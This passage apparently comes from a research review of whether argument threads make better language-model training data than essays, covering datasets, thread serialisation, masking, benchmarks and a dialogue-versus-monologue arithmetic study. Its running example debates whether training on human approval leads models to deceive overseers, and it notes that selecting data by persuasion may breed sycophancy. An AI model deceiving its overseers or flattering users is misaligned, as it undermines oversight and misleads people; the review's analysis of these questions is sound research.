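Kialo has the tidiest reply structure. Its discussions average 204 claims, but the median is 68 because a few are very large. Moderators require each entry to make a clear claim and give a reason for it, so that it can stand alone. This makes the trees easy to process, but it removes the replies that depend on earlier messages, which a model could learn from in ordinary threads. The last message in the running example begins "Granted where someone can establish what happened", which makes little sense without the message before it. Gurjar and colleagues note that people on ChangeMyView often refer back to earlier messages in this way. Even on Kialo, Agarwal and colleagues' model judged whether a reply was an attack more accurately when it was also given the claims further up the tree.

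The newer ChangeMyView sets simplify the trees. ArgCMV's exchanges average 1.68 turns, so few of them go far beyond an objection and an answer. ArgCMV also includes only exchanges between two people, so it leaves out every chain in which a third person takes up the argument, as someone might have done in the running example by mentioning the proof about deception.

SAD's dialogues are longer, at 3.69 turns on average, but they overlap. Its 392,822 dialogues contain about 1.45 million turns in total but only 722,812 distinct messages, so the average message appears in about two dialogues. This is presumably because dialogues that branch from the same message share everything before it. If a researcher split the dialogues randomly between training and testing, many test dialogues would open with text the model had already seen. Assigning all dialogues on a topic to the same side of the split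 would avoid this.

The peer reviews are linked in finer detail. Annotators marked which sentences make up each argument, then matched each of the reviewer's points to the part of the rebuttal that answers it. Some points went unanswered and have no match. This makes the set unusually relevant to one of the abilities that threads might teach, keeping track of which objections have been answered. The labels don't record whether an answer was any good or whether the reviewer accepted it, so an evasive reply gets the same label as a refutation.

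OpenDebateEvidence consists of "cards", which are excerpts from published sources. Each card has a citation and a "tag", a one-line summary of what the debater wants the excerpt to prove. The labels record which side used the card and in which speech, but not which opposing card it was meant to answer. A model could therefore learn from this data how to support a claim with a source, but much less about how well a claim holds up after an opponent replies.

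### Attacks, support and concessions

Attack and support relations, which mark whether one piece of an argument opposes or supports another, give a rough measure of how essays differ from exchanges. *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (2024) lists 4,841 support relations and 497 attacks in a corpus of persuasive essays, so about 9% are attacks. On Kialo, support makes up between 40% and 60% of the replies in the vast majority of discussions. Part of the gap arises because the essay labels connect parts of one author's case, while Kialo's connect whole claims by different people. Even so, training on those essays would expose a model to attacks far less often than training on Kialo would.

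The presidential debates seem to lie at the other extreme. Goffredo and colleagues count 21,687 attacks and 3,835 support relations, which makes 85% of the relations attacks. That share looks doubtful even for rivals for office, because the same corpus contains 26,055 premises, and a premise usually supports a claim. With only 3,835 support relations, most premises would have none. A separate set from the 1960 contest between Nixon and Kennedy is almost evenly split, with 356 support relations and 378 attacks. Either the annotators left most premises unconnected or the published counts have the two labels swapped. It would be worth checking the data before using it to teach a model what counts as an attack.

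A concession doesn't fit either label. In the sixth message of the running example, the writer accepts part of an objection and rejects the rest, but on Kialo they would have to file the message as an attack or as support. ArgCMV more crudely counts everything the original poster writes as arguing for the original opinion and everything anyone else writes as arguing against it. If the original poster writes "you have convinced me", ArgCMV still counts that message as arguing for the view they have just given up.

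SAD does better here. People in open discussions don't simply alternate between sides, so annotators judged each message's stance separately. Their agreement was good, with a kappa of 0.78, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, because very short posts rarely contain an argument, Liu and colleagues also cut the first message of fewer than ten words from each dialogue, along with everything after it. This removes many jibes, but it also removes concessions such as "Fair enough, I hadn't thought of that" and whatever the two people said after agreeing on the point.

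Li and colleagues describe a dataset with richer labels, CAMAL, which marks moves such as asking a question, clarifying a point or challenging a premise. But labelling becomes harder as the text becomes more natural. In *SENSEI-ASG*, Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas (2026) had people graph the arguments in comments under *Guardian* articles. Agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.57), partly because it was hard to tell which comments contained arguments at all. Clayton and colleagues also found that an earlier set of graphs, built from a curated debate collection, was unlike real online debate in its language, length and complexity. Kialo's strict moderation gives reason to expect a similar problem there.

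### What a change of mind looks like in the data

ChangeMyView is especially useful because it records how some arguments turn out. When a reply changes the original poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (the symbol Δ) and explains how and why. Moderators also require posters to give reasons for their opinion at the start and to engage with replies. Because many people try to change the same opinion, researchers can compare successful and failed objections to the same claim held by the same person, which no collection of essays allows.

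Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, used a language model to label replies on the forum with ten persuasive strategies, then tested which ones were associated with deltas. In the table, a positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta, with the other variables in the statistical model held constant.

| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
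|---|---|---|
| Granting a point or offering a compromise | +0.86 | < 0.001 |
| Showing empathy or gratitude | +0.39 | < 0.001 |
| Citing credible sources or expertise | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Logical reasoning, data or analogies | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Finding fault with the poster's assumptions or arguments | −0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Changing the subject | −0.48 | < 0.001 |

These findings are correlations. Logical reasoning was the most common strategy, so its presence is weak evidence that the reasoning was good, and people may attack a poster's assumptions more often when the poster is stubborn. Tan and colleagues, who also make no causal claims, found that links to evidence were associated with successful persuasion and intense language with failure. Still, a developer who selected training text by its deltas would select for tact at least as much as for sound objections, which increases the risk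 of sycophancy.

A delta also doesn't show how much the poster changed their mind. Freeborn and colleagues distinguish abandoning a view, revising it, and admitting that someone has a good point, and they note that a yes-or-no signal awarded by one person almost certainly misses smaller shifts. Suppose someone posted the claim from the running example on ChangeMyView. The objection about later checks might earn a delta because it persuaded the poster to remove the word "will", even though they still believed most of the claim. The objection that honesty is simpler to learn might make the poster a little less confident but earn no delta.

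The absence of a delta is even harder to interpret. In threads with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were about three times as likely to succeed as the tenth. The advantage remained when they counted only people new to the forum, so experience does not explain it. Early challengers may take the best objections, but the poster may also have stopped paying close attention by the time the tenth arrives, so a good objection could fail just because it is late.

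Long exchanges on ChangeMyView are the least informative about outcomes. When a challenger had replied five times in a back-and-forth with the poster, the success rate was about 1 in 3,000, and none of the 129 exchanges with six or more replies succeeded. Tan and colleagues suggest that such persistence can be a sign of futile insistence. This is a problem for the present question because long rebuttal chains are what distinguish threads from essays, and on ChangeMyView they almost never end in a change of mind. Most just stop, and readers can't tell from the text whether the last speaker had the better argument or the other person left for an unrelated reason.

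### Votes, ratings and repetition

Several collections record how much people liked an argument. Kialo's users vote on the impact each claim has on its discussion. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict an argument's persuasiveness from the number of likes it received, and its scores agreed well with human ratings. But people like arguments partly because they agree with them. On a forum where most readers expect capable models to deceive their overseers, a careful defence of the view that honesty is simpler to learn would probably earn fewer likes than a weak attack on it. The match with human ratings doesn't remove this bias if the raters also favour what they already believe.

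IBM's ratings don't come from the audience of a particular forum, but the arguments are very short. ArgKP21, a widely used set built from Rank-30k, contains 6,549 arguments that average about 20 tokens, compared with an average of 197 tokens in ArgCMV. A typical ArgKP21 argument is "There are issues more important to fund than space exploration." A rater can judge whether that sentence is clear and relevant, but it contains hardly any reasoning to assess. IBM also chose the topics and gave the writers a financial incentive to argue well, so the arguments are cleaner but less like unpaid ones, without the personal experience and rhetorical flourishes that are common on ChangeMyView.

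Roush and colleagues offer more detailed judgements for a sample of 85,600 cards. For each card, a language model filled in 25 fields, including how strongly the evidence supports the claim and how well it would survive predictable counter-arguments. These fields resemble the strength ratings in LMCA, whose experts rated far fewer arguments by hand. Nobody has checked the model's labels against expert raters at scale, and Roush and colleagues advise against treating them as the truth. A model trained on these labels could learn the labelling model's mistakes.

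They also suggest a sign of quality that is easier to obtain, the number of times a card appears, since debaters copy evidence that works. One sample card, tagged "Biodiversity loss causes human extinction", has 122 duplicates. So many copies show that debaters find the card useful in a round, which depends on what judges reward. Training on the duplicates would reinforce the wording of such claims.

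### People with a side to defend

Competitive debaters prepare evidence for both sides of a topic, so OpenDebateEvidence contains both, with about 2.4 million pieces labelled as negative and 1.9 million as affirmative. A model might learn from it to make a serious case for a view it would otherwise dismiss. But debaters usually write the argument before looking for evidence, so they can leave out a source's caveats when those don't help. The thinkers cited may also be less balanced than the topics. Roush and colleagues report that the highest levels of debate have increasingly rewarded teams who cite postmodernism, critical theory and related schools, and that writers on the political right are mostly marginal.

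Presidential candidates also have fixed sides, and their real audience is the voters. Goffredo and colleagues labelled 2,744 fallacies in their debates, of which 58% are appeals to emotion and 12% are personal attacks on the opponent. A model could learn to recognise bad arguments from these labels, but a model trained to continue the transcripts without the labels would learn to produce more bad arguments.

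Peer review is closer to what people want from an argument about alignment, since both parties know the subject and reviewers have to point to specific faults. But authors want their paper accepted, which gives them a reason to defend it on points where they privately agree with the reviewer, and to give way on small points where they don't. A model can't tell from the text alone whether a concession is sincere or tactical.

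### Text about alignment itself

Few labelled collections cover topics close to alignment. Li and colleagues mention ADEA, a set of dialogues about the ethics of future AI applications. These questions are also contested, but they concern whether a particular use of AI is acceptable rather than what a training method will do to a model. For claims like the one in the running example, the main sources are the papers and forums where people make them.

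The Alignment Research Dataset draws on research papers, whole websites of AI labs and individual researchers, recommended course readings, video channels, and selected posts from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Its fields include title, author, date, full text, votes and topic tags. Forum posts also have a field for the number of comments, but none for the comments themselves or for links between replies. The dataset is therefore mostly a collection of standalone essays, without any objections raised in the comments.

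Its maintainers warn that the LessWrong posts overrepresent "doom and existential risk" and advise caution in training models on them. In a test of reasoning, a model trained on these posts might give a higher probability to the claim that training for human approval teaches models to deceive, merely because the claim appears so often in the posts. Raters from the same forum could mistake this for better judgement.

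Unlike the dataset, the LessWrong crawl records each comment's parent, depth in the tree and position, so a researcher can rebuild the whole exchange. The comments date from 2006 to May 2026. The median post has 4 comments, but 26% of posts have none and the longest thread has 2,001. One chain of replies is 91 levels deep. The median comment is 60 words long, which is several times the length of an IBM argument but short for a careful objection to an essay.

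The comments have no attack or support labels, and each has only a net score, which doesn't separate "this is a good argument" from "I agree". Commenters have retracted 10,239 comments, or 1.1%. Retractions are the closest thing in the crawl to ChangeMyView's deltas, but someone might retract a comment because an opponent persuaded them, because they had misread the post, or because they regretted the tone. Many concessions must be in ordinary replies, where nothing marks them as concessions. Five of the most active commenters wrote over 58,000 comments between them, about 6% of the total, so a model could learn their personal habits of argument along with anything more general.

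The comments may offset the posts' emphasis on doom, because readers object to it there, or they may reinforce it, if most commenters already agree with it. The crawl covers the whole forum, including posts on household objects, and has no topic tags, so researchers would first have to pick out the threads about alignment.

The two alignment collections are more useful together. The Alignment Research Dataset has tags, and both collections record web addresses, so a researcher could look up the dataset's LessWrong posts in the crawl and obtain the same essays with and without replies. The researcher could then train one model on the posts alone and another on the posts with their threads. The second model's data would contain more text and more authors, so a fair test would also need a third model trained on the posts plus enough other alignment essays to match the length of the replies.

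### Consent and licences

People who post an argument publicly have not necessarily agreed to its use in a dataset, and OpenDebateEvidence is the clearest case. Debaters publish their evidence on a shared website so that opponents can prepare, and the site's organisers approved the dataset. But the 2024 release linked evidence to schools, tournaments, opponents and judges. It shortened debaters' names to two letters but left full surnames in the file paths. Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, took it down in late May 2026, and an anonymised version returned about two months later.

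Roush and colleagues accept the privacy criticism. They say that permission to disclose evidence for competition was not permission to compile people's names, schools and records in one table. They also accuse some critics of using privacy as a pretext for opposing any use of language models in debate. The new release drops 26 columns but leaves the evidence text unchanged, so someone could still match a card to its user by searching the original website. The deleted columns include the round and the opponent, so it is now much harder to pair the two teams' evidence from one debate, which a study of rebuttals would need to do.

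Gurjar and colleagues were more cautious with ArgCMV. They left out comments that users had deleted or moderators had removed, replaced usernames with random strings, and released only the key points and the identifiers of posts and comments. Other researchers have to fetch the text from Reddit under its rules. This respects people who later delete what they wrote, but two teams fetching the text a year apart may train on slightly different data.

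The alignment collections leave more of the rights and privacy checks to the user. The Alignment Research Dataset carries the MIT licence, which is permissive and common for software, but much of its text comes from papers and websites whose authors hold their own rights. The LessWrong crawl lists its licence as unknown and grants no rights in the posts. Nobody has systematically removed personal information from it, and some of its threads discuss the writers' mental health, religion or private decisions.

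## Does the reply structure survive when a thread becomes training text?

Serialisation, which flattens a tree of messages into one sequence of tokens, often destroys the reply links. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Lo and colleagues, 2024) describes an open training corpus with 80 billion tokens of Reddit text, in which each post and comment is a separate document. A model trained on that text gets objections without the claims they dispute, unless the writer quoted those claims.

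### Six messages in a line

The running example has two branches under its opening claim (message 1). In one, someone objects that honesty is simpler to learn (2), someone answers that overseers' mistakes follow patterns (3), and someone supports the answer with a proof (4). In the other, someone proposes later checks (5) and gets a partial concession (6). Suppose people posted the messages in the order 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4.

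When the thread is listed by date, the answer about overseers' errors comes right after the proposal for later checks, and the message that begins "Granted" comes right after that answer. Without the reply links, its writer seems to be granting that overseers make errors. But date order preserves what each writer could have read before posting, which the bare tree leaves out.

Sorting messages by votes is worse for training because it can put a reply before the message it answers. If a concession got more votes than the objection, the model has to predict "Granted where someone can establish what happened" before the objection appears.

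Depth-first order follows one branch to its end before starting the next, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. With a marker such as "reply to 1" in front of message 5, the text keeps every link and contains each message once. But three messages from the other branch now separate the opening claim from the proposal for later checks, and the model has to learn to use the marker to connect the two.

A model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and a mask can block some of them. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes a mask that lets each comment draw only on the comments above it in its own branch. Message 5 can then draw on message 1 but not on the three messages between them. Positions also follow depth in the tree, so messages 2 and 5 both come directly after the opening claim.

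*Tree Training* (2025) applies the same rule to branching records of AI agents' work, and extends it to models that keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. When one branch ends, the summary includes text that doesn't belong to the next branch, so the method starts each new branch with the summary from its parent.

A mask can hide messages that a reply depends on. Suppose a newcomer responds to the opening claim with a seventh message that proposes later checks again, and someone replies that message 6 has already dealt with this. The model has to predict that reply without seeing messages 5 and 6, so the example doesn't train it to notice when an objection has already been answered.

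Another option is to write one document for each path from the root to a leaf, here 1–2–3–4 and 1–5–6. Each document reads like a conversation, but the opening claim now appears twice, and real threads can require many more copies. For *LongSocialBench*, a test of how well models read threads, Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) collected 30 long discussions from ChangeMyView. The opening posts have an average of 259 direct replies, so this method would produce an average of at least 259 copies of each post.

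*The Pile* (2021), another training corpus, avoids most of this copying in its text from Hacker News, a technology forum. It keeps one path for each top-level comment and, at each step, follows the reply that has the most replies of its own. The running example would be kept whole. In a thread with more branches, though, a rebuttal so good that nobody answered it would be dropped in favor of a provocation that drew ten angry replies.

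| Format | Running example | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| By date | 1, 2, 5, 3, 6, 4 | Who could have read what | Reply links |
| By votes | For example 4, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3 | Readers' preferences | Reply links and order |
| Depth-first with markers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | All links, one copy of each message | Timing |
| Depth-first with a mask | The same, with other branches hidden | Each message's own branch | Timing, references across branches |
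| One document per path | 1–2–3–4 and 1–5–6 | Whole rebuttal chains | Links between branches; repeats early messages |
| Separate messages | Six documents | Wording | Everything about the exchange |

The order can affect learning even when it loses no information. *Order Matters* (2015) compared two small models trained to write out a sentence's grammatical structure, which is also a tree. The model that wrote it depth-first scored 89.5% on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall), and the model that wrote it level by level scored 81.5%. Those models were producing trees rather than reading them, so the result only suggests that the choice of order may matter here.

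### Cuts and filters

Developers usually split training text into pieces of a fixed maximum length. *Building a Swedish Open-Domain Conversational Language Model* (2021) describes a model trained on text from a web forum in records of at most 400 tokens, so the model generally did not have the full thread when it predicted the next message.

If each message in the running example were 150 tokens long, cutting the depth-first text every 400 tokens would give three pieces. The first would end partway through message 3. The second would contain the proposal for later checks but not the claim it attacks, so the marker "reply to 1" would refer to a message missing from that piece. The third would hold only the last two thirds of the concession, and the model would have to predict that text without the objection that prompted it.

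Quoting partly prevents a reply from losing its parent when a thread is cut. In a sample record from the Swedish forum, the second user's reply begins by quoting the first user's question, so the question stays with the reply even if the two posts are separated. Cutting between branches also helps, as does repeating the parent at the start of a new piece. Current models accept inputs far longer than 400 tokens, and LongSocialBench's discussions, with a median of about 73,000 tokens, fit into the context windows of all 18 models tested on it. But a developer who trains on shorter pieces still has to decide where to cut.

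Filters can break a reply chain before anyone serialises it. Soldaini and colleagues removed Reddit comments that were shorter than 500 characters or had fewer than three votes. One reason they gave for the vote threshold was that deeply nested comments tend to have lower scores, but anyone who wants long rebuttal chains needs those comments. The length threshold would also remove more than half the comments on LessWrong, where the median is 60 words, and all six messages in the running example as written.

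### How much is a reply link worth?

A model can learn how a reply depends on its parent only if the parent is in its context. Without the parent, the model can still learn what forum replies tend to sound like, and that "Granted" often precedes a "but", but not why a reply conceded one objection and not another.

The case where the parent is in view but unmarked is less obvious. Suppose n earlier messages are visible and any of them might be the parent. A model that already knows how replies depend on their parents could make a prediction for each candidate and average them:

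p(reply | thread) = (1/n) Σₖ p(reply | thread, parent is k) ≥ (1/n) p(reply | thread, true parent).

Taking logarithms shows that this model's loss on the whole reply is at most log₂ n bits higher than if it had been given the link. Message 6 has five earlier messages, so the difference is at most 2.3 bits. At a typical 3 bits per token, the loss on a 150-token reply is 450 bits, so the marker can reduce the loss by only about half a percent.

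The markers may still be useful, because the calculation assumes a model that can already follow replies, and a model still learning to do so may need the links much more. But the result does mean that average next-token loss is a poor test of whether a model has learned to follow an argument. Two models could have almost the same loss even if only one can identify which objection the concession was about.

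### Training only on the replies

A developer can also choose which tokens count. With mₜ set to 1 for tokens in the reply and 0 for everything before it, the loss becomes

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

On the path 1–5–6, ordinary training teaches the model to write the opening claim, then the objection, then the concession. If only message 6 counts toward the training loss, the model still reads the other two messages, but they affect training only by helping it predict the concession. The model is then trained to respond to the claim that human approval leads to deception, but not to assert it. This also solves the problem of repeated openings, because each reply can count once, with the messages above it as context, even if it lies on several paths.

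The choice of replies then strongly affects what the model learns. If only attacks are chosen (messages 2, 3 and 5), every training example ends in an objection, and the model may learn to object to whatever it reads. If only the last message in each branch is chosen, the model learns to imitate whoever had the last word, who on a forum may be the person with the most time to post.

### Paths and context on Kialo

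Bolton, Calderwood and colleagues (2020), in *High Quality Real-Time Structured Debate Generation*, trained a small model to write replies using paths from the debating site Kialo. They observed that most paths through a debate tree make nonsensical debates, because a single speaker would end up on both sides. So they used Kialo's attack and support labels to decide where one speaker stops and the other begins. Each turn is a claim followed by any number of claims that support it.

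| Extraction method | Prompt | Response | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | A claim and its supports | One or more further supports | 222,852 |
| Contradicting | A claim and its supports | An attack and its supports | 211,355 |
| Complex | A claim and its supports | Either of the above | 432,999 |
| Multi-turn | A debate so far | An attack and its supports | 459,643 |

In the running example, the contradicting method would pair the objection from simplicity with a response made of messages 3 and 4, since the proof supports the answer about overseers' errors. The method can't represent the concession in message 6 well. If someone labeled message 6 as support for message 5, the method would join them into one turn, as though the person who proposed later checks had also conceded part of the point. If someone labeled it as an attack, the concession would become another disagreement.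 The multi-turn method always makes each speaker disagree with the one before, so its training examples never show a speaker conceding to another.

Crowd workers rated the generated debates at 3.19 out of 4 overall, against 3.51 for debates made from real Kialo paths. This small gap is weak evidence that the generated debates were close to human quality. In the printed sample, a speaker discusses whether it is "acceptable to kill a sandwich", so the raters can't have been following the argument closely. Bolton and colleagues' lasting contribution is the extraction method. They adapted a 2018 story-writing model, far weaker than current ones, and did not train a comparison model on the same claims without their paths.

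There is better evidence that earlier messages carry useful information. Agarwal and colleagues trained small language models to classify Kialo replies as attacking or supporting their parent messages. A model given only the reply and its parent was right 79.86% of the time. GraphNLI, which used up to five messages above the reply and gave nearer ones more weight, was right 82.87% of the time, so it made about 15% fewer errors. Part of that gain may come from other differences between the two models.

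A cleaner comparison changed only which nearby messages GraphNLI was given, all with equal weight. It scored 81.96% when given a message's ancestors and 80.44% when given messages from a random walk, which sometimes included sibling branches or later replies. This favours formats that keep a message's ancestors together. But the gains are modest, perhaps because Kialo's claims have to stand alone, and ancestors should matter more on an ordinary forum. The result also isn't direct evidence about next-token training, since GraphNLI learned from labels to choose between two answers.

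### How well do current models read threads?

LongSocialBench tests models on threads included in the prompt. Its 1,462 multiple-choice questions cover 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, ChangeMyView and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In one question, a commenter says that the small software firms they know have all found search advertising less profitable. The model has to pick the reply that offers the same kind of evidence for the opposite conclusion, by citing owners in other trades whose results have held up.

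Five human readers averaged 72.4% on a sample of the questions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 63.0% when told to eliminate wrong options before answering. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, so the gap may already be smaller. The differences between question types are more informative. Across the 18 models, average accuracy fell from 59.8% on the role of a single comment to 50.7% on how a reply relates to its parent and 38.6% on how behaviour differs between branches.

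The next table shows how accuracy depended on the input. Flat retrieval means showing the model only the comments that best match the question, by shared words or similar meaning.

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole thread, with the relevant part pointed out | 55.0% |
| Whole thread | 43.9% |
| Comments or regions chosen by a language model | 42.1% |
| Largest connected groups of replies | 41.1% |
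| Whole thread in shuffled order (subset of questions) | 40.4% |
| 50 comments from flat retrieval | 39.0% |
| Only the text of the question (subset of questions) | 38.0% |
| 20 comments from flat retrieval | 37.2% |

Retrieving 20 comments apparently helped no more than providing no thread at all. Those 20 included only about 20% of the comments that the question writers had cited as evidence, and retrieving 50 raised this to about 31%. The cited comments that were retrieved also appeared without the comments around them. The largest groups of connected replies helped more, even though they weren't selected for relevance to the question, but this may be because they contained more text.

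Shuffling the messages lowered scores by only 3.5 points compared with the full thread. That difference is rough because the shuffled test used fewer questions, but it suggests that these models got limited value from the order of the messages. Liu and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.7 different kinds of help on 510 questions. Pointing out the relevant part of the thread raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 66.7%, while telling it how to classify each comment raised it to 81.4%. The model apparently had more trouble judging what a comment was doing, such as whether it counted as a concession, than finding the relevant part of the thread. Keeping the reply links in the training text might not be enough to teach that judgment.

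Developers also can't count on a model to restore reply links that serialisation has removed. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis*, Ravi, David and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts of students' group work into threads. When GPT-4.1 was given a whole transcript, its agreement with human annotators was only slightly better than chance, with a kappa of 0.10. When it worked through ten utterances at a time, kappa rose to 0.67. It was good at matching answers to questions but poor at detecting changes of topic. It would probably do better on forum posts, which are tidier than speech, but a training set built on guessed links would still contain many wrong ones.

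### Has anyone run the direct test?

No published experiment appears to compare how well models reason about contested claims after training on intact argument threads versus the same messages flattened or shuffled. A few experiments come close in different ways.

In the closest experiment on real forum text, Soldaini and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on Reddit text in three formats: separate messages, comments from a thread joined into a dialogue without the opening post, and whole threads in one document. Separate messages, which discard the reply structure, gave the best results. However, the tests covered common sense and school science, such as choosing a plausible next sentence for a description of an everyday scene, and isolated comments may teach these perfectly well. Soldaini and colleagues suspected that the artificial formatting used to join the messages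 had worsened the results, but left the question to others. A much larger model might be less affected by the formatting.

Falcon's developers report that they found no benefit from their tree mask in cursory experiments on tasks the model attempted without examples. They also searched web pages for arguments, by counting transition words, and for conversations, by looking for speakers' turns. The text they found improved performance significantly, but there was too little of it to use. That result combines arguments with conversations, and either might have helped only because the writing was better than on the average web page.

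*Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding* (2020) compared models trained on everyday conversations in their original order with models trained on shuffled turns. The models trained on ordered dialogue usually did better, but by at most 2 percentage points, and the two kinds were almost equally good at predicting ordered dialogue. The paper concludes that such models make poor use of dialogue structure. The models were small and early, and casual conversation may need less context than an argument does. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt the assumption in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) that next-token training would push a small model, trained on groups of three consecutive turns, to learn how responses depend on earlier turns. Anyone who expects threads to teach reasoning makes the same assumption about harder material.

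### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would take a set of real threads and prepare four versions of each: a one-sided essay, a two-sided essay, the messages in shuffled order without reply markers, and the intact thread. Copies of the same starting model would each train on one version, with several runs per version. In the running example, the two-sided essay would include both objections, the answers, the proof and the concession, but in one author's prose.

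| If this version does better | than this one | the likely reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided essay | One-sided essay | Objections and answers help, even without a thread |
| Shuffled messages | Two-sided essay | The original writers' separate voices help, even out of order |
| Intact thread | Shuffled messages | Reply order and links help |
| Intact thread | Two-sided essay | The thread format as a whole helps, with the arguments held constant |

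Comparing the intact thread with the one-sided essay would come closest to the practical question of whether to train on forums or essays. But the two differ in more than reply structure, so a gain could come from the objections alone.

A one-sided essay has to leave out the objections, so only the other three versions can have equal content. To match their length, its writer would need to add more support for the same conclusion. Half the one-sided essays should argue against the claim so that the model doesn't just learn one side's view. If a language model writes the two-sided essays, they may be clearer than the forum posts, which would give them an advantage because of their prose. Rewriting the thread's messages with the same model, while keeping them separate, would reduce that difference.

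The versions should have equal numbers of tokens, both in the input and in the loss. Training only on replies has no obvious counterpart for essays, so it should be tested in a separate experiment. The effect of the markers that show who is answering whom should also be tested separately. *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) offers a useful design, with original transcripts, shuffled utterances, and transcripts without speaker labels. A thread experiment could similarly remove the markers but keep the order, which would show whether a model needs the markers.

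The test claims must be new to all the models, and new wording isn't enough. The thread about human approval and deception also contains the main objections to the claim that human feedback teaches manipulation, so both claims belong on the same side of the train-test split. The test questions should appear in plain prose as well as in thread form, since a model trained on threads might do better on threads just because the format is familiar.

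LMCA scores only single critiques, so the test would also need items that span several replies. If the model trained on intact threads did better than the model trained on shuffled ones for single critiques but not for these longer items, its gain would probably have little to do with following an argument.

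## Where answers can be checked, do dialogues and critiques teach more than model solutions?

The closest controlled comparison of dialogue with monologue uses arithmetic puzzles instead of arguments. Kim and colleagues trained copies of the same small model on either dialogues or monologues about the same puzzles, then measured how quickly each copy improved with practice. The puzzles come from Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by calculating (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

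### The same puzzle in two voices and in one

A larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, wrote both training sets. It produced 3,600 dialogues between two to four invented characters, and the team kept 600 that reached a correct solution. It also wrote a correct single-voice solution to each of those 600 puzzles.

In a sample dialogue, a mathematician and an engineer are trying to make 32. The mathematician begins with 30 − 25 = 5, and the engineer proposes multiplying by 4. The mathematician notices that this gives 20, the engineer starts again, and they agree on the right equation. In the monologue for the same puzzle, a single speaker works straight through to the right equation and checks it.

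Supervised fine-tuning on 500 of these texts was only a warm-up. The models then went through 250 steps of reinforcement learning on Countdown, with the reward

R = 0.9 × correct + 0.1 × format,

where each term is 1 if the model gets that part right and 0 if it doesn't. Sounding like a conversation earned nothing. Another copy of each model skipped the warm-up and went straight to reinforcement learning.

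| Model | Reinforcement learning step | Accuracy after dialogue warm-up | Accuracy after monologue warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 40 | about 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | about 18% |

Training on dialogue clearly gave the models a head start, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the advantage lasted. The main text says the models trained on dialogue reached a higher final accuracy, while the caption under the learning curves says the two kinds of model eventually converge. The Qwen model with no warm-up also caught up with the one trained on dialogue, rising from near zero to about 58% by step 250. A head start saves computing time but is a weaker result than a lasting improvement in reasoning.

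### Was it the dialogue or the mistakes?

Both sets use the same puzzles and the same writer, which rules out several explanations. But in the sample texts, the dialogue includes a failed attempt and a recovery, while the monologue has no mistakes. A model that solves puzzles by trial and error has to learn what to do after a failure, and one voice could demonstrate that as well as two. Training on monologues with the same false starts would show whether the second speaker adds anything.

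The Llama experiment gives some reason to think that dividing a text by speaker matters little. To keep the texts comparable in length, Kim and colleagues joined all the characters' turns into a single block of reasoning for that model, and dialogue still did better. A thread differs from an essay partly in having such divisions, so this result is weaker evidence about threads than the word "dialogue" suggests.

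The team's definition of conversation is broad too. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four behaviours in written reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives in conflict, and reconciling them. "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict of perspectives, and trying another approach counts as a shift, though people do both when they think alone. Gemini found seven perspectives in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's work on rephrasing one sentence about flinging hatred into a fire. Gemini was good at counting the speakers in real debates with the names removed (a rank correlation of 0.86). This shows it can tell voices apart when several people are talking, but a model's reasoning may contain only one voice.

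On 8,262 problems, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B showed most of these behaviours much more often than comparable models without reasoning training, even after the team controlled for the length of the reasoning. Using a statistical model, the team attributed about a quarter of the reasoning models' accuracy advantage to conversational behaviour, but this is a correlation. Conversational behaviour was also more common on harder problems.

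Questions, shifts and conflicts became more common during reinforcement learning even in the Qwen model with no warm-up, but reconciliation barely increased. That makes sense in Countdown, where a failed equation has nothing worth keeping. Reconciliation matters a great deal for contested claims, though, and practice at arithmetic doesn't reward the kind of partial concession that ends the running example.

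A conversational style doesn't guarantee good reasoning either. To illustrate how two distinct voices emerged in training, Kim and colleagues use a sample from step 120 in which the model has to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. It tries eight combinations, gives two different totals for the same sum, and concludes that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) solves it.

### From sums to political claims

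Kim and colleagues also tested whether the head start carries over to another subject. They warmed up models on Countdown dialogues, this time written by GPT-4.1, and then rewarded them for sorting political claims into true, half true and false. The 23,299 claims and their ratings came from PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation. At first, these models improved faster than models with no warm-up.

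This comparison had no monologue group, so the head start may have come from seeing worked solutions of any kind. PolitiFact had already ruled on every political claim used, so the reward could be based on known verdicts even though such claims are often controversial. There is no such verdict on whether training on human approval leads to deception.

The largest effect in the study came without any training. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, many of them linked to a recognisable kind of text. One component in a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 responds to words such as "Oh!" that express surprise in conversation. As the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, the team adjusted its activity at every token:

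h′ = h + s·d,

where h is the activity in one layer, d is the direction of the surprise component and s is the strength of the push. With s = 10, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. With s = −10, it fell to 23.8%.

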